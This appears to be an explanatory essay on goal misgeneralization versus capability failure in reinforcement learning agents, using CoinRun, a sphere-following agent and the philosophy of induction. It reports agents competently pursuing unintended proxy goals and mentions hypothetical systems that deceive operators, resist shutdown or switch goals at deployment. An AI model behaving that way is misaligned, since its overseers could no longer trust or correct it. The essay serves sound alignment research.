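# Goal failure or capability failure: how the verdict depends on the task description and the level of analysis

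## What separates a wrong goal from a lack of ability?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained artificial agent meets a situation unlike those in its training, keeps its skills, and uses them towards something its designers did not want. AI safety researchers contrast this with capability misgeneralization, in which the skills themselves break down in the new situation. A chauffeur who drives expertly to the wrong town illustrates the first kind of failure, and one who drives into a ditch illustrates the second. The chauffeur can say where he meant to go, but a game-playing neural network cannot, so observers must judge it by its behaviour, which they can often describe as either kind of failure.

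### Reward, policies and new situations

Most agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. The agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, according to a rule the designers wrote. The rule by which the agent turns observations into actions is its policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the agent acts in the environment repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When training ends, the designers usually freeze the weights, so the reward no longer affects how the agent behaves.

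An agent's training covers only some of the situations it will meet. Researchers call a difference between the training situations and later ones distribution shift, such as when the lighting changes, the floor becomes slippery, or a new player joins the game. Machine-learning systems commonly do worse under such a shift. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argued that "doing worse" covers failures with quite different consequences, and reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their talk slides illustrate the other kind of failure, a loss of ability, with an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple running-and-jumping game. The agent lost its abilities when they changed the contrast of the picture it received.

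### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent in a new environment earns little of the reward it was trained on but still acts in a goal-directed way, as if it were optimizing some other reward. The intended goal is what the designers rewarded. The behavioural objective is the reward the agent appears to be optimizing, which an observer infers from its behaviour. To assess whether behaviour is goal-directed, they compare how well it fits an agent with a goal and how well it fits a device without one, using a method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues.

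*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition meant to cover any learning system, including those trained without a reward. In the new setting, the model must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal but consistent with some other goal. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well.

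A model's behaviour in a given setting is consistent with the goal of performing a task if one can view the behaviour as solving that task, meaning that the model performs it well without further tuning. Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and because goals in this sense are relative to a setting, a model may have one set of goals in training and a different set in the test. For their own examples, they also require that the task be non-trivial and that the model's score on it be close to the best possible. Without some such condition, every behaviour would be consistent with the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so a robot spinning on the spot would count as performing the task of spinning well.

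Shah and colleagues' use of "goal" is inspired by the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a strategy of prediction. One could predict a chess program's moves by studying its code, or by treating it as a player that wants to win, believes its queen is under attack, and acts sensibly given both. The second method is much quicker and mostly works, and it doesn't require settling whether the program really wants anything. They likewise use "goal" to mean a good summary of what the model achieves in a given setting.

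The definitions differ on how to classify an agent that purposefully pursues the wrong goal but could not have achieved the right one. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this would count as goal misgeneralization, because the agent gets low reward while acting in a goal-directed way. Shah and colleagues classify it as a capability failure, because they also require that the agent be capable of achieving the right goal. They consider this extra condition an improvement because it isolates the cases that worry them. The same episode can therefore be classified either way, depending on the definition, even when the facts about it are the same.

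### The agent that follows its partner

Shah and colleagues illustrate both kinds of failure with a single agent, which makes it a good test of how cleanly the two can be separated. Researchers at Google DeepMind originally built the agent to pick up a skill by watching someone else, as described in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). Their game takes place in a simulated three-dimensional landscape with bumps, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. A player must visit the spheres in a cyclic order, which is random in each episode and hidden from the player. The player gains a point for the first sphere they enter and for each correct next sphere, and loses one for a wrong sphere. Either direction round the cycle is correct, so with five spheres a player who guesses the order has a one in twelve chance of being right.

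The agent could find the order by trial and error, using the rewards as evidence, or by watching someone who already knew it. During training it shared the world with a scripted bot that knew the order and that disappeared and reappeared from time to time. The agent got no reward for following the bot, though an additional training signal pushed its network to keep track of where the bot was. It learned to follow the bot, memorise the route, and continue alone after the bot had gone. Over 1,000 trials, every complete cycle it made went in the direction the bot had shown.

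Shah and colleagues then flipped this agent's observations vertically. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they call a capability failure. When they instead replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next, the agent crossed the terrain as skilfully as before, but it followed its partner from one wrong sphere to another and scored far worse than a policy that acts at random. They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent imitated the demonstration when it should have navigated to the rewarding spheres.

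The anti-expert case looks so clear because the agent's observations include its past reward, so the network received every lost point as an input. Shah and colleagues remark that the agent could in principle easily realise that it was visiting the wrong places. They suggest it should have followed the partner at first, noticed the penalty at the first wrong sphere, and then explored until it found the right order.

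But exploring until one finds the right order is a skill, and there is good evidence that this agent lacked it. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it cannot solve the task when there is no bot in the world, though agents of nearly the same design could. Seeing the difference requires the score the team used to measure dependence on the bot. The score averages the agent's gains over playing alone in two conditions, one with the bot present for the whole episode and one with it present for only the first half, after dividing each gain by the bot's own total. An agent that ignores the bot scores about 0. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, because it earns only half the points when the bot leaves halfway through. An agent that follows perfectly and remembers what it saw scores about 1.

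In a small, flat world with four spheres, the score rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the bot, then towards 1 as it learned to remember. The score then fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising, because the agent had begun to experiment. It tested different orders, settled on the right one, and went round more efficiently than the bot. The agent that Shah and colleagues used was trained differently. Its training programme widened the range of worlds when the agent was learning well from the bot and narrowed it when the agent was not, which held the score between about 0.75 and 0.85. In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the same team note that even when only the size of the world grows in this way, the agent no longer reaches the experimenting phase.

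The anti-expert example can also be read as a failure to learn from observed reward, which is a lack of ability. On this reading, the agent was after reward all along but had never learned to treat a lost point as evidence about the order. Which reading fits depends on how the task is stated. If the task is to get to the rewarding spheres, and the relevant abilities are the ones Shah and colleagues list, traversing the environment and imitating another agent, then the agent had the abilities it needed and used them for the wrong purpose. If the task is to work out the order from whatever evidence there is, the agent lacked the main ability. Shah and colleagues' condition that the model be capable of the intended goal does not decide between the readings, because a little tuning might have supplied the missing skill. In the small world, experimenting developed out of following, and agents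 trained with no bot to follow scored nothing. To test whether a little tuning is enough, one would have to train the agent briefly without a bot and see how quickly it learned.

One trial in the 2022 version supports the goal reading. The bot goes round correctly for 900 steps, then starts to go wrong, and the agent follows it. By then the agent had seen the correct order and collected points from it, and the same agent continues on a route it has seen when the bot disappears, so it had nothing left to discover. A defender of the capability reading can reply that the agent lacked the ability to tell a reliable guide from an unreliable one. The team's own remarks support both readings. The team describes the agent as a case of "objective misgeneralisation", which implies a wrong goal, and finds this unsurprising because the agent had only encountered near-perfect experts. But its proposed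 remedy is to train the agent with a variety of experts so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore for itself, which are skills.

### Why the verdict matters

People who distinguish goal failures from capability failures do so mainly because they expect goal failures to be more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. The sphere game shows this on a small scale, since doing nothing or acting at random usually earns 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert earns a large negative score. Applying the argument to powerful systems that deceive their operators or resist being shut down is an extrapolation, and Shah and colleagues present their own stories of that kind as speculative.

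The remedies differ as well. An agent that lacks ability needs more or better training. Extra competence only makes an agent with a wrong goal better at pursuing that goal, but training it in situations where the intended goal and the learned one call for different actions might help. Langosco and colleagues found that this kind of variety reduces goal misgeneralization and that other kinds are not enough, since the game levels they started from were already diverse. Shah and colleagues also hope for methods of inspecting a network's internal computation, which could expose a model that "knows" its actions are not what its designers intended, knowledge that would be absent from a model that cannot do the task.

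These expectations are based on *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that grew out of joint work with Evan Hubinger and others on learned systems that pursue objectives of their own. Mikulik proposed splitting robustness, which engineers usually treat as a single measure of how well a system keeps working in new situations, into two axes. One is for capabilities and the other is for alignment, meaning roughly the match between the objective the system pursues and the one its designers chose. A system breaks in a new situation if its capabilities do not carry over, but if they do and its objective does not, it will competently achieve something else. More robustness is therefore not always better, and for some systems one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

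Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes separately, whereas robustness as a single quantity can be measured by the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar situations. A commenter on the note suggested inferring the reward the system is pursuing from its behaviour in the new situation, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on that reward. But this assumes that one can infer the reward from behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

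Another commenter asked for a capability failure that was not also a failure of objective. Someone offered an image classifier that gets a picture wrong, but was asked why that isn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately". Another example was a robot that plans by searching through possible moves and does badly in new places because the search is too hard for it. The person who offered it admitted that even this robot could be described as pursuing an odd reward very well, but thought that was "probably going too far", since people do tell incompetence from bad intent, and experiments with extra training or different prompts often show which is at work. The distinction matters more if, as one conjecture in the same discussion has it, capability failures will go away as systems grow while alignment failures get worse. Shah and colleagues say that greater scale often makes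 systems more robust, and they list its effect on goal misgeneralization as an open question.

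## How can one failure in the CoinRun game be described both ways?

The standard example of goal misgeneralization also comes from CoinRun, the running-and-jumping game in which Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the picture. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of which move, and the character dies if it touches one. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

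The paper describes the task as "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". That phrase contains two instructions, to get the coin and to get to the end. In the original game, an agent can follow either one with the same result, because the coin is always at the end.

### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues set up a test in which following one instruction no longer meant following the other. In their version of the game, the only reward is 10 for the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin placed at random anywhere the character could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Nothing happens there when the coin is elsewhere, so the agent stays until time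 runs out.

Agents trained by other teams fail in the same way, so the failure is not a quirk of one training run. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show their agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind it. Koch and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the original experiments, report that another team's published CoinRun network behaved like their own in the modified game.

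The failure is also easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of its training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels, about 2,000 in 100,000, made goal misgeneralization much rarer on the test levels, and larger shares made it rarer still. Adam Shimi, commenting on the 2021 account, read its graph as showing a fall by a factor of three. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level during training. In the test, their agent went for the coin wherever it was.

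### Counting the two kinds of failure

For their graph, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but reached the end. This rule treats reaching the end as the test of ability. An agent that could not make out a coin in the middle of a level would be counted the same way as one that saw the coin and passed it by, provided both finished the level. The rule sensibly separates two visibly different outcomes, but the resulting counts can't be evidence for the goal reading, because the rule presupposes it.

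The researchers also changed where they counted capability failures. In 2021 they counted both kinds of failure on the test levels, where the coin was placed at random. By that count, capability failures became more common as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose. Shimi guessed that these agents had learned that they should do something more complicated than go right, but weren't yet competent enough to do it. If he was right, an agent with a better goal looked less able because it was attempting something harder. In the 2022 paper they counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end and an agent rarely had to look for it.

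Armstrong and colleagues show one level that would be awkward to count as either a goal failure or a capability failure. Their agent stays stuck on the left, near some monsters, with the coin close by. The sorting rule treats getting stuck as a capability failure, but Armstrong and colleagues explain the behaviour by the agent's goal. They suggest that it is trying to get round the monsters and carry on to the right, whereas an agent that was after the coin would jump straight to it, since the monsters no longer matter once the level is over. A second agent, which they had trained to go for the coin, did jump straight to it.

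An agent with no interest in the coin will often run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy that ignores the coin would miss it and still finish the level, which they count as goal misgeneralization. Even the agent that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level did this less often than that baseline. They do not explain why. The agent may sometimes have gone for the coin, or it may have died more often before reaching the end, which does not count as goal misgeneralization.

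Two replications point the other way. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their trained agent and found that it earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues compared their agent with a script that moves right and jumps at random. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the agent in 59.13%, and they attributed the difference to the agent's skill in avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines. The comparison by Shah and colleagues is the cleanest of the three, because it changes what the agent can see without changing its skills. It suggests that the coin had almost no effect on where the agent went, but the result would be the same whether the agent didn't care about the coin or didn't recognise it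 in an unfamiliar place.

### How the researchers described it

Langosco and colleagues describe the failure both ways. In their introduction, they write that an agent whose coin never moved during training "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", so that it uses its skills to reach the wrong place. This suggests a capability failure, since recognising things is normally an ability, and the changed contrast, their own example of a capability failure in this game, was also a problem of perception. Yet in the caption to their picture of the moved coin, they write that the agent's capability for solving levels carried over and its goal of collecting coins did not. In their results, they write instead that the agent learned to move right rather than to move to the coin. On that account, it never had a goal of collecting coins that could fail to carry over.

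When they first wrote up the experiments, Koch and Langosco granted that their agents had failed to learn the general capability of pursuing the coin. But they thought it "more natural" to say that the agents had learned a robust ability to avoid obstacles and get through levels, along with an objective something like getting to the end. They did not claim that the first description was mistaken, because they thought nobody could draw a sharp line between capability failures and goal failures from behaviour alone. They saw failures as lying on a spectrum from the incapable to the capable but misdirected.

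Others have been less cautious. Jacob Hilton, who had studied the inner workings of an earlier CoinRun agent, commented on the 2021 account that there was "no doubt" the agent is best described as trying to get to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on the dangers of AI systems that act on their own, presents this reading as fact, reporting that the agent "in fact learns" to go to the end of the level.

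The goal reading has the advantage of predicting more. Someone who thinks the agent is heading for the end can predict where it will finish on a new level, while someone who thinks only that it can't find coins in unfamiliar places can't predict whether it will wander, stop or turn back. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that this kind of prediction can be accurate. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings, which included colours and shapes that none of the agents had met in training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score for how strongly the agent preferred it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest with 89.73%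 accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

These scores serve as a description of the agent's preferences, but they might also measure how easily its network detects a given object. Brown and Young found that shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, in line with earlier findings about networks that process images. That finding concerns perception as much as preference. The two readings of CoinRun compete only as explanations of why the agent missed the coin, since an agent can both head for the end of the level and be unable to spot a coin anywhere else.

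### One run, three task descriptions

The table gives verdicts on the same behaviour under three descriptions of what the agent was supposed to do. In each case, the agent gets past the obstacles, misses the coin and finishes at the right-hand wall.

| Task description | What the agent kept | What it lost or never had | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the level | Running, jumping, avoiding obstacles, reaching the end | Nothing | No failure |
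| Collect the coin | Running, jumping, avoiding obstacles, which are all the skills the task is taken to need | The right target | Goal failure |
| Find the coin wherever it is, then reach it | Running, jumping, avoiding obstacles | Finding a coin that is not at the end | Capability failure |

The second and third descriptions specify the same result and differ only in whether finding the coin counts as a skill the job requires. If it does, the agent lacked a required skill, but if only movement counts, the agent had all the skills it needed and must have used them for something else.

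One lesson from the table is that a verdict of failure needs a stated task, because behaviour alone isn't a success or a failure at anything. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this for another of their agents, which learned to go to a yellow line in a maze and then, faced with a yellow gem and a red line, usually went to the gem. They write in a caption that this is goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. This dependence on the task is harmless. A cook who makes an excellent soup has still failed if the customer ordered stew, and the written order shows which dish the customer wanted.

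The table doesn't establish the much stronger claim that no task description is better than any other, so that the verdict is up to the observer. Anyone can write down many descriptions of a task, and most of them will be poor. One can even turn any failure into a capability failure by adding to the task the ability to do whatever the agent did not do. By this method, a chauffeur who drives expertly to the wrong town would count as lacking the ability to drive to the right one.

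The recipe works only because it ignores the difference between having an ability and using it. A capability reading of CoinRun has some content if it means that the agent could not pick out a coin away from the end wall, even when doing so would have served its goal. This claim about the network may be false, and evidence from inside the network or tests that nobody has yet run on the agent would bear on it. Watching the agent run past the coin doesn't settle the question, because the agent would do that whether or not it could pick out the coin.

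Shah and colleagues' definition of capability allows for a little extra tuning, so it offers a partial way to check whether the original agent had the skill. The agents in the 2% result met randomly placed coins during their ordinary training, so that result shows that the skill is easy to acquire along the way, but not how close the original agent was to having it. An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues is a closer test. After training an agent with the coin at the end, they let it explore 50 of the new levels without reward. Their method then produced two guesses about what the reward had been for, and a person picked the right one. The agent trained on that guess for another 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the standard agent's 200 million, and then got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

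That favours the goal reading, since so little extra training is unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the definition does not specify how much tuning counts as a little or what score is good enough. The method is also proprietary to the company that employs some of the researchers, so the result is hard for others to check.

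### Does the reward favour one description?

If one task description should take priority, the obvious candidate is the one the designers built into the reward. That description does rule out the first row of the table. The agent is rewarded for getting the coin wherever the coin lies, and Langosco and colleagues judged the agent by the same rule in the test. By that rule, an agent that stands at the end wall with the coin behind it has done badly, even if it can be described as having finished the level.

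However, the reward does not separate the second row from the third. The agent gets 10 if it takes the coin and nothing if it doesn't, with no separate reward for noticing the coin or heading towards it. Anyone who wants to divide the task into an aim and a set of skills has to do so on other grounds.

Langosco and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning one can formally distinguish capabilities from goals, because capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward function. By this test, the CoinRun agent's failure is a goal failure, since it handles platforms and monsters well but is wrong about what earns reward. This is probably the best argument for the second row, but the disputed step, spotting a coin in a picture, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is not a matter of knowing how the game's world behaves,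 and it isn't quite a matter of knowing what earns reward either, since an agent might "know" that coins are rewarded and still fail to see one. Understanding a reward function is also something an agent can do well or badly, which makes it look like a capability.

The same overlap appears in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an engineering paper on agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. The paper treats the split between goals and capabilities as a sensible abstraction from behaviour. But judging a target takes ability, because the agent has to work out whether and how it could get there. An agent that judges targets better also chooses fewer bad ones, so the paper's one remedy reduces both goal and capability failures.

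The reward is also a better standard for judging the agent than an account of what it learned. Armstrong and colleagues point out that on the training levels "get the coin" and "go to the right" are the same reward function, since every action that earns reward under one earns it under the other. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define such levels generally, using a true goal and a proxy that matched it in training but may not match it later. A level fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training on such a level never gives the agent a reason to stop pursuing the proxy. The definition treats the two goals unequally because, they explain, they are interested in whether training discourages the proxy. The agent had no access to that interest, and on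 its training levels it received exactly the rewards it would have received for reaching the end.

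## Does good behaviour in training show which goal was learned?

If an agent takes the coin on every training level, any goal it has must lead to the coin on those levels, but many different goals would. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an example about emeralds to show that any record of past cases fits infinitely many rules that disagree about the next case.

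### Green, grue and the coin

Goodman picks a future time t and calls a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue, because t has not yet come. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, a gem researcher's notes therefore confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

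"Grue" looks like a trick because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied by defining a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with these two words would have to mention t to define green. They would define it as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Which word looks contrived depends on the language one starts from, although some philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that certain properties are more natural than others in any language.

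The same construction works for goals. The CoinRun agent might have learned to reach the coin, to reach the end of the level, or to reach the coin until deployment, when its designers stop training it and put it to use, and the end from then on. All three goals lead to the same actions in every training episode, because the coin was always at the end and deployment had not yet happened. Goodman's reply to the objection that such examples are contrived also applies to the switching goal. One could invent a word for "the coin until deployment and the end afterwards" and another for the reverse, and a speaker with only those two words would have to mention deployment to describe an agent that always goes for the coin.

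The moved-coin test counts against the coin goal, but it can't separate the end goal from the switching goal, since both take the agent past the coin once training is over. In this agent, though, the way the network works rules out the switching goal. The network computes each action from the current picture alone, with no memory or access to the date. Once the designers freeze the weights, it responds to a given picture in the same way on any date. It could only switch if something in the picture changed at deployment, and in the test only the coin's position changed. A goal that depended on that position, "reach the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise reach the end", would be the same as the end goal. An agent whose observations included the date, or some other sign of deployment, could have the switching goal with the same training record.

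### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies a similar puzzle to the meaning of words. Kripke presented it as an argument that struck him when he read Ludwig Wittgenstein, without endorsing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*).

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits both functions. The sceptic argues that if she wants to keep to her old meaning, she should answer 5.

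She might appeal to a rule she learned, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. Dorst (2014) describes Kripke's answer in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap formed by joining two heaps, one of which has 57 or more items. She can explain "count" by a further rule, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too.

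A better reply is that she means plus because she is disposed to add when someone asks her for a sum. A set of teaching notes, *rule following*, lists three objections. A person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases, she has none for numbers too large for her to take in, and if her dispositions determine which rule she is following, she can never make a mistake.

The objection about mistakes is the goal-or-capability question in miniature. Suppose the woman answers 5 to 68 + 57. She may be trying to add and have slipped badly, or she may be computing quus without any error. The first would be a failure of ability and the second a competent pursuit of the wrong function. A list of her dispositions, however long, contains only the answers she would give and doesn't mark which of them are slips. If one decides that she means whatever function her answers fit, no answer is ever a slip.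 An observer who reads an agent's goal off its dispositions in the same way turns every capability failure into a goal failure. (Philosophers who work on miscomputation ask the same question about calculators and computers.)

The other two objections matter less for a neural network than for a person. A frozen network produces an output for any picture it is given, including random noise, so its dispositions have no gaps. It also doesn't tire or die halfway through a long calculation.

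### Testing a saved copy of the agent

People who agree that the training record fits several goals can still disagree about whether the agent had a definite goal during training. One view is that it did, but observers lacked the evidence to tell which. Another is that there was no fact about which goal it had. A third is that there was a fact, and it consisted in what the agent would have done on levels it had not seen.

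Engineers often save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. One could load a checkpoint from halfway through CoinRun training and put the coin in the middle of a level. The moved-coin tests that Langosco and colleagues report used finished agents, so this is a thought experiment, though it would be easy to carry out. Suppose the checkpoint runs past the coin to the end of the level.

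On the view that only evidence was missing, the run supplies some. It counts against the coin goal but not against some others. "Go right" and "go to the end wall", for instance, also matched the agent's behaviour on every training level, and they still match it when the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals for their finished agent by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Goodman's construction guarantees that some pair of goals will still fit the results of any finite series of tests, so on this view an observer can rule out the rivals that matter in practice but never all of them.

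A checkpoint's weights determine how it would respond to a moved coin before anyone moves it. The strong version of the no-fact view, that nothing made the agent an end-seeker rather than a coin-seeker until somebody moved the coin, is therefore false of a checkpoint. Two checkpoints with identical training records could respond differently, in which case they were already different agents before the coin was moved.

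The weaker version is closer to the conclusion of Kripke's sceptic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives that conclusion as the claim that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means. Applied to the checkpoint, the claim is that the weights determine the behaviour, but nothing determines whether that behaviour is a competent run to the end or a failed search for the coin. Moving the coin doesn't refute this version, and looking inside the network may not either. If researchers found a part of the network that responds to coins, they would still have to work out whether it responds to coins in general or only to coins beside a wall, which is the same problem as telling counting from quounting. They would be better off than Kripke's sceptic allows, though, because they can test that part of the network on as many coins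 in as many places as they like.

The view that the fact about which goal was learned lies in untried behaviour suits the checkpoint best, because we can test the checkpoint in new situations. Dorst discusses a related proposal by Frank Jackson, who tried to exclude grue by asking what would have happened otherwise. If nobody had examined the emeralds in the notebook before t, they would still have been green, but they would not have been grue. Dorst thinks Goodman could answer that this depends on which imagined situation counts as most similar to the real one, and that speakers of the grue language would judge similarity differently. With a checkpoint, nobody has to rank imagined situations, because we can move the coin and watch what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues have in effect already done this for the last checkpoint, which is the same network as the finished agent.

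One difficulty with this view, however, is that the answer may change from one checkpoint to the next. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 online post, describes an agent that earned reward by chopping trees in a world where trees grow back faster when more are left standing. The agent first chopped regardless of how many trees remained, and later only when there were more than six, so it had no single goal throughout training.

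An agent can also have parts that would do different things. The CoinRun agent had a network that chose actions and a "critic", a component that learned to estimate how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the wall was permeable, the agent went through it and away from the place the critic rated highest. On the training levels, the agent's actions had always matched the critic's estimates.

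Mistakes also remain a problem for this view. If the checkpoint falls into a pit on the way to the coin, the view seems to imply that the checkpoint was aiming for the pit. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* proposes a solution for human speakers. The paper treats a disposition as a real state, distinct from a person's answers, that she acquires through learning and that produces those answers. A network could then be in a coin-seeking state and still miss a coin when something interferes. To use this idea, researchers would have to find the state in the network and say what counts as interference without assuming which outcomes were errors.

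### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the obstacles into two kinds.

Representational unidentifiability, as Amin and Singh call it, arises because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each leaves the best behaviour unchanged. For example, subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four places into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the agent should still behave the same way. They compare this to counting in dollars or cents. They also include the case of an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Any behaviour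 is then as good as any other, so no experiment can rule this case out.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any that has been observed. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y, which lies on one of the shortest routes. In a maze with different walls, the agent's behaviour reveals that y is rewarding. A third maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

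Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can arrange the environment freely can reduce this second kind of uncertainty to any desired level. The procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of places to find the best and the worst. For every other place, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds to measure the place's value. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. Estimates from a single environment can be poor. In simulated mazes where the best square was worth 10, even the best single-maze method was off by more than 5 on the square it judged worst.

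Langosco and colleagues explain goal misgeneralization by analogy with confounding in experiments. The analogy applies to both the agent and the people watching it. The agent couldn't tell from the reward whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level, and observers then couldn't tell from its behaviour which one it had learned.

Amin and Singh's result depends on two assumptions that Goodman and Kripke would not grant. The first is that the agent acts optimally, which excludes a coin-seeker that misses coins. The second is that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment, which excludes a goal that switches at deployment. If both assumptions hold, a checkpoint that runs past the coin values the end of the level more than the coin. When people argue over whether a failure is one of goal or of capability, they are disputing the first assumption.

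In a later online discussion, Langosco granted that the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization has many flaws, including that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution, though he knew of no definition without flaws of a similar size. The CoinRun program gives a reward of 10 for a coin anywhere, so it defines the reward on new levels too. But a reward for reaching the end would have produced the same network, since the two rewards were identical on the training levels. Calling the result "misgeneralization" therefore depends on what the designers wanted on new levels, which was never part of what trained the agent. When the reward comes from people rating the agent's behaviour in training, there may not even be a program that defines the reward in new cases.

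### Entrenched words and learned habits

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used words in the past. On his account, a hypothesis is fit to extend to new cases if it has supporting instances, no counterexamples and some cases still unchecked, and if it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. One hypothesis overrides another when its terms are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more often to make predictions. People have long made predictions with "green" but almost never with "grue". Dorst notes that this record belongs to the class of green things rather than to the word, so a synonym of "green" would be just as well entrenched.

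In CoinRun, the rule excludes the switching goal but doesn't help choose between the other two. "Coin" and "end of the level" are both ordinary terms, so neither goal overrides the other. Goodman counts both hypotheses in such a tie as "nonprojectible". Dorst also argues that Kripke's sceptic defeats entrenchment, because past uses of "green" also fit grue and so don't show which class of things people have been talking about.

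The rule would also need a different kind of history to predict what a network learns, because it relies on the record of a community of speakers, and a network trained only on CoinRun has no part in that record. The network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others, could play the same role. The philosopher W. V. Quine similarly argued that natural selection had given people an innate sense of which things are alike. Goodman objected that green and grue had served equally well until now, so selection had no basis for favouring one. The objection also applies to training, where the reward was the same whether the network pursued the coin or the end of the level. But the network could still be biased towards one of these goals, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on such biases.

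They expect networks to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or that bring reward more often, as humans care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. The 2022 post gives a reason to expect training to favour simple goals. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's weights, so the networks that pursue it fill a larger region of the space of possible networks, and training is more likely to land there. With only three weights, a goal that fixed one would correspond to a surface, while a goal that fixed two would correspond to a line. The two people who proposed the idea ran no experiments, and a commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

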